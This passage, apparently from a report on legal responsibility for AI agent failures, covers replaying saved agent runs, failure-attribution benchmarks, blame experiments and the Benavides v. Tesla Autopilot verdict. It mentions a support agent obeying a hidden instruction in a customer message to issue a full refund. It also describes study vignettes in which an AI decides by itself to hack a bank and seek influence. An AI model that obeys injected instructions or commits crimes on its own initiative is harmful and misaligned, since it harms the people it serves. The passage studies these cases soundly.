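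It is easy to restore a saved run incorrectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 runs partway through a benchmark in which tools fail at random, then restored and continued them, with a fixed script standing in for the language model. Restored copies of the same run always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An expert who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the error. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

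None of the differences changed the final result, which is reassuring if the only question is whether the client lost money. A language model might react to a failed tool less predictably than a script that just retries.

The developer's conduct is the hardest to replay. Switching the confirmation step back on or adding an account number to the instruction takes a minute. But the developer's careful alternative was to train a model that asks instead of guessing, and retraining could easily cost more than the $120,000 in dispute. Shah's tool can swap in another model from any step onwards, but a rival's model would only give a charge on the replacement baseline. A later version of the same model with the fault repaired would be a better substitute, although other changes between versions could also affect the result.

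Different firms also hold the material needed for a replay. The developer has the model, the deployer has the agent's standing instructions and its record of tool calls, and the property firm has the manager's message and the roofers' invoice. If the developer has withdrawn a closed model, nobody else can run it. Each firm has a reason to withhold evidence that hurts its case, so a court would probably have to order disclosure from all three before an expert could run the replay.

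### Finding the step that went wrong

Replays can also show where in a run an agent went wrong. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

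To find that step, the tool goes back to each point in the run, resamples the model's decision and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can also seem to matter, because everything after it changes. The tool therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference. For failures that need two mistakes, it estimates Shapley values by sampling. In a test where the correct values were about 0.455 for each of two steps and zero for a third, it estimated 0.44, 0.45 and roughly zero. Shah validated the tool only on artificial cases like this one, and it does not cover runs in which the model uses real tools with lasting effects, such as a live bank account.

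*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run with a corrected version and reruns the steps after it. The step counts as responsible if any of several corrections makes the run succeed. This is another but-for test, so several steps can each get the full score.

Many other tools skip the rerun and have a language model read the record of the run. According to Shah, the best earlier accuracy at naming the faulty step was about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Newer models did much better when Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 had the best scores for naming the right agent, with 67% on short runs and 82% on long ones. The best scores for naming the right step were 52% on short runs and 39% on long ones. The percentages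 imply that there were only 28 long runs, so the 82% could easily be off by more than ten points.

Accuracy may keep rising. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models, and the classifiers identified the faulty step much more often than the models' own answers did. For one model on short runs, accuracy was 48% with the classifier and 14% with the model's own answers.

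Tools have scored much higher, but mostly on errors that researchers planted. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that finds the exact step in 91% of the benchmark's text runs. On two sets of failures that agents had produced by themselves, it found the step in 27% and 37% of cases. On planted errors in agent systems that it had not seen in training, it was right 49% of the time, about as often as always picking the last step would be.

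Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason for the gap. In one of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, is therefore correct 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

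Results on natural failures are a better guide for a court. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5's first choice was correct 45% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8's 42%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may be too low. But a claimant in a civil case generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a tool that is right 45% of the time can't do that by itself. There may also be more than one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can often explain a failure, and that careful analysts may reasonably name different ones.

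Even a perfect tool of this kind would not divide the loss among firms. In the base case, it would identify the step where the agent picked the wrong roofers, but all three parties' careless acts came before that step. The missing confirmation screen might not appear in the record, since a log lists what happened, not checks that someone switched off.

These tools could still save investigators time. On the *CatchBench* failures, Duan and colleagues' tool included the correct step in its top three choices 78% of the time, so an expert could start by replaying those three. The expert would still need to ask each firm which safeguards it had changed.

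## How people and juries divide responsibility

In the United States, juries often decide how much each party should pay, and few jurors will have heard of the Shapley value. If ordinary judgement already followed one of the formulas, jurors could apply it with little training. If a formula's results differed greatly from ordinary judgement, the people bound by it might think it unfair. Psychologists have tested Chockler and Halpern's measure directly, and some of their results are also relevant to the other formulas.

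### Counting triangles

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) compared the measure with two simpler ones. Each of their 69 participants played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, the players had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Participants then saw everyone's answers and the team's result, and rated each player's responsibility for it from 0 to 10.

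The rule for winning differed between three groups of participants. In one group, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than six. In another, it lost if any player was off by more than two. In the third, it won if at least one player got the exact number.

For example, the four players in a round under the second rule might be off by 4, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last players' errors would each have lost the round alone, so neither player was decisive, and a but-for model gives everyone 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives those two players 1/2 each, or 5 points out of 10, and the others 0. The third model matches responsibility to error, so the players get 4, 1, 2 and 3.

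Chockler and Halpern's measure fitted participants' ratings best. Its median correlation across participants was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.46 for the but-for model and 0.42 for matching. It was the best model for 52 participants, matching was best for the other 17, and the but-for model was best for none.

The but-for model and Chockler and Halpern's measure give the same score to any decisive player, so the measure's advantage comes entirely from rounds in which some players contributed to the result without being decisive. People still held those players responsible, which suggests that jurors would resist the but-for defence in a case like the failed flag, where each company blames the other's failure.

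Still, a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation in a typical participant's ratings unexplained. This is partly because participants cared about the size of an error. They blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3, even when both missed the same cut-off.

### Teams with different roles

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, pointed out two other explanations for the result. People might divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, or they might blame a player less when others fail too, because the task then looks harder. All the players in the triangle game had the same role, so these explanations predict much the same ratings as Chockler and Halpern's measure.

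Zultan and colleagues described a hypothetical team of four chefs whose meal succeeds if the main course, the dessert and at least one of two starters are good. When all four dishes failed, the average blame for a starter chef was 5.55 on a seven-point scale. It fell to 4.46 when only the other starter was good, but stayed about the same, at 5.43, when only the main course was good. Three chefs failed in both of these cases, so people were not simply dividing blame by the number of failures.

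Chockler and Halpern's measure explains the fall, because a good second starter makes the first less important. But it predicts that the starter chef's blame should rise from 1/3 to 1/2 when the main course is good, and it didn't. It also gives all four chefs 1/3 when everything fails, whereas participants blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more.

Zultan and colleagues suggest that people notice how many routes there are to making someone decisive. Their revised score is still 1/(N + 1), but N gets smaller when there are several routes:

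N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes needed on each route. They tested the revision on 40 Americans, using the example of a team that wins if player D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. If all four fail, D becomes decisive after one change (to C) or two (to A and B). N is then 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and D's score is 0.6.

Zultan and colleagues did not test the Shapley value, but it is easy to work out for the same team:

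| Player | Average blame (out of 20) | Chockler and Halpern | Several routes | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 19.25 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/12 |
| C | 15.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| A | 13.00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| B | 13.35 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The Shapley value and the revised score both rank the players as participants did. When B succeeded, C's blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87, which surprised Zultan and colleagues because none of their models predicted it. The Shapley value accounts for this drop, since C's share also falls, from 3/12 to 2/12.

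People's blame ratings seem to partly match the Shapley ranking of who mattered more, but the Shapley shares are much too far apart. D's share is seven times A's, while participants gave D only about one and a half times as much blame. The Shapley value also predicts more blame for A when B succeeds, but A's rating did not rise.

Participants also blamed players whose failure made no difference. If C succeeds, the team no longer needs A, so A's failure is not a cause of the loss under the NESS test and A's Shapley share is zero, yet they still gave A 8.13 out of 20. A later review, *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013), describes this habit as a major limitation of models that tie responsibility to making a difference. Participants may have been rating how well A played, which would be a sensible way to judge a teammate but a poor reason to charge a company for a loss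 it did not contribute to.

### What depended on each player beforehand

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) posed the most serious challenge to Chockler and Halpern's measure. It compared two teams of four in which every player failed. One team needed all four players to succeed, while the other needed only one.

No player on the first team was decisive, because the other three failures would have lost the game anyway. Each player's degree of responsibility is 1/4. Any player on the second team could have won the game alone, so each has a degree of 1. But the 40 participants held players on the first team more responsible than players on the second.

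Lagnado and colleagues attribute this to how critical a player seems before anyone has played. A player whose success is essential bears more responsibility from the start than one with three possible substitutes. In their model, responsibility after the event depends on both how critical the player seemed beforehand and how close the player came to being decisive. When the team's structure stayed the same, participants also held a player more responsible if he was decisive.

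The first team resembles the failed flag, where both companies had to do their part, and the second resembles the base case, where any one precaution would have been enough. Jurors who think like these participants might therefore be harsher on each company in the failed flag than on each party in the base case, other things being equal. The but-for test gives the opposite result, and the Shapley value gives members the same share in either kind of team if the teams are the same size.

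Ordinary judgement should count against the formulas here, because there is a good reason behind it. A deployer that knows its alerts are the only way to stop a fraud has a stronger reason to keep them switched on than a deployer with two other safeguards in place. Dividing responsibility by fault can take this into account, since each party should have considered how much depended on it.

### An AI that robs a bank

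The team experiments left out knowledge and intention by design, and none of them involved an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied both in five studies with nearly 700 British and American participants. In most of their stories, an AI system hacks into accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. Each rating was separate, so the ratings are not shares and often add up to far more than 100.

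In the first study, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides to hack a bank. The AI's average causal rating was 80 and Brown's was 42. The second study repeated this story with an added detail about Brown's political ambitions, and the ratings were 80 for the AI and 51 for Brown. When Brown instead told the AI to break into the accounts, his causal rating rose to 82 and the AI's fell to 62, while his blame rating rose from 50 to 87.

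In another version, Brown only mentioned his political plans, and the AI decided by itself that money would give it more influence. Participants still rated Brown 48 for causality and 49 for blame, almost the same as when he had asked for money. That seems high, given that he had only talked about his plans. Ratings near 50 may partly reflect participants' uncertainty, which is another reason not to read these numbers as percentages of fault.

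The third study swapped the roles. When an AI told Brown to make money and he chose to hack the bank, he scored 93 and the AI scored 27. A human who chose the crime scored higher than an AI that made the same choice (93 against 80), and an AI that made the vague request scored lower than a human who made it (27 against 51).

Other research is mixed on whether people blame machines less than people. In studies that Carro and Lagnado cite, people blamed automated cars more than their drivers, but blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision on a farm. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), which did not involve AI, found that participants held a company that made the decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. People might likewise hold a deployer less responsible if it only switches on a developer's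 product, but the deployer in the base case made its own decision to remove the confirmation step.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study added a careless developer. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors despite finding in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, Brown only asks for money and then goes grocery shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI properly.

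| Average rating | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking: causality | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Brown orders the hacking: blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money: causality | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Brown asks for money: blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The developer was furthest from the crime but still got high blame ratings in both versions. The ratings were about the same whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one. However, Brown's conduct also differed between the versions, so this doesn't show that people treat recklessness and neglect the same.

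Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI. The causal rating of Brown, the user, fell from 51 in the second study, which had no developer, to 38 with the developer, a statistically significant drop. The AI's rating fell from 80 to 73, which was not significant. But the difference between the two falls was not significant either.

The two groups also read slightly different stories. The version with the developer left out Brown's political campaign, as did the first study, where his rating was 42. His rating with the developer was only 4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. But leaving the AI unsupervised may have raised his rating and hidden a real effect. The claim that a developer shields the user is therefore plausible but not well supported.

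The evidence is stronger for a change in another measure, how likely participants thought the theft would have been without each party. The rating without Brown was 38 in the first study and 57 once there was a careless developer. Participants may have applied the replacement baseline to the user, thinking that some other user would soon have set off the same faulty AI.

The fifth study left out the developer and split the AI into a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Brown had only asked for money, his causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. His rating was also well below the 42 he received in the first study, so the missing campaign can't explain the whole drop. The tool's causal rating was 78 and the language model's was 69. When Brown had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI made no significant difference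 to his rating.

The formulas predict a different pattern. Assuming that every party was necessary for the theft, they give:

| Change to the story | Degree of responsibility and but-for charge | Shapley share | Participants' causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking instead of asking for money | No change | No change | Brown rises from 51 to 82, AI falls from 80 to 62 |
| Brown and the AI swap roles | Same score for each role | Same share for each role | Higher for a human in either role |
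| A careless developer joins | No change for Brown or the AI | Brown and the AI each fall from 1/2 to 1/3 | Brown falls from 51 to 38, AI from 80 to 73 |
| The AI becomes two necessary parts | No change for Brown | Brown falls from 1/2 to 1/3 | Brown falls from 51 to 25 |

None of the causal measures can explain the first row, because Brown's request was equally necessary in both stories. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame and dividing by fault both can, since a user who orders a crime expects it and one who asks for money does not. This doesn't refute the causal measures, which leave out what Brown intended. But participants changed their ratings of causality as well as blame, so a juror who hears the word "cause" may already be thinking about fault.

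In the third row, the causal ratings for Brown, the AI and the developer add up to 193, compared with 130 for Brown and the AI before the developer was included. People therefore did not treat responsibility as a fixed sum, which agrees with Chockler and Halpern's formula. If the fall in Brown's rating is real, they also reduced one party's responsibility somewhat when another was added, as the Shapley value does.

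The last row is the most worrying for a court because describing the AI as two components cut Brown's rating by more than the Shapley value would, even though nobody in the story behaved differently. A user's lawyer could exploit this by walking the jury through the language model, tools, memory and planner one at a time. Carro and Lagnado note that legal causation often rests on common sense. That is a good reason to study common-sense judgments, but not to build this effect into a formula. A court could reduce the effect by telling jurors to judge the firms instead of the components.

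### Benavides v. Tesla

Real juries have to make their percentages add up to 100. Rescaling the blame ratings to do the same, with the AI left out, gives the careless developer 69% and the user who asked for money 31%. The jury in the best-known American verdict on an automated system divided responsibility in nearly the reverse proportions.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that helps keep the car in its lane and at a suitable speed. While he was reaching for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

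In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for an Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. According to Electrek, the jury saw internal evidence from Tesla and compared how the company had marketed Autopilot with what it did. Brett Schreiber, the victims' lead lawyer, told CBT News that the verdict reflected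 shared responsibility, but stressed that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do.

Tesla's supporters say that McGee alone caused the crash. Several business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that he overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product.

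This dispute is mostly about the baseline. If a careful manufacturer in 2019 would have built the same car, Tesla's carelessness added no harm and its share is zero under every causal formula. If a careful manufacturer would have added the missing features, Tesla's share depends on whether those features would have worked. The appeal court could therefore reduce Tesla's 33% share to zero without comparing its conduct with McGee's.

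### Who pays after the verdict

The 33% also had less influence on what Tesla owes than one might expect. If $43 million was 33% of the compensation, the jury valued the whole loss at about $130 million, all of which Tesla could have had to pay under joint and several liability. Punitive damages bring Tesla's total to $243 million, nearly twice the loss, although the jury assigned it only one-third of the responsibility.

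The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury that found the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily. But fault percentages are only comparative, as Richard Wright argued, so a company can be less at fault than a very reckless driver and still deserve punishment.

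The size of the punitive damages is more open to criticism. The business groups note that the award is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation. They also say that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met all the industry's standards, and that Tesla did. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $172 million.

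The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### Several methods fit the same 33%

The jury could have reached its unequal split by starting from equal causal shares and adjusting them for fault, so the verdict isn't clear evidence for dividing by fault alone. If the crash needed carelessness by both Tesla and McGee, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 50%. A jury that thought McGee's conduct was twice as bad as Tesla's could adjust those shares to about 33% for Tesla and 67% for McGee.

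But jurors may have doubted that the missing features would have worked. Let p be the chance that they would have prevented the crash, and assume that there would have been no crash if McGee had watched the road. The harm function, as a probability of the crash, is:

- v(Tesla, McGee) = 1
- v(McGee) = 1 − p
- v(Tesla) = 0

Tesla adds nothing if it joins first and p if it joins second, so its Shapley share is p/2. A jury that divided responsibility this way and thought p was 66% would give Tesla exactly 33% without comparing anyone's fault. If the jurors instead assigned Tesla the full difference it made and McGee the rest, they would reach 33% if they thought p was 33%. We can't tell from the result alone which method the jurors had in mind, or whether they just agreed on a number that felt right.

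Other verdicts don't narrow this down much. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. That could have made jurors more willing to blame Tesla, but the evidence and the drivers' conduct also differed. Two trials are too few to separate these explanations, and settled cases produce no percentages.

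Benavides shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer substantially responsible even when the user was obviously careless. In the Uber case, by contrast, the safety driver took nearly all the blame. The Benavides verdict does not show how jurors would divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, because Tesla both built Autopilot and sold it to drivers. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues does not show this either.

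Courts could learn more from future verdicts by asking jurors, before they choose percentages, how likely the missing safeguard was to have prevented the harm and how badly each party behaved. If the jury in the Tesla case had put that likelihood at 66%, an equal split of the preventable part of the risk would have been enough to explain the 33% it assigned to Tesla. At 95%, the 33% would have to reflect a judgement about fault.
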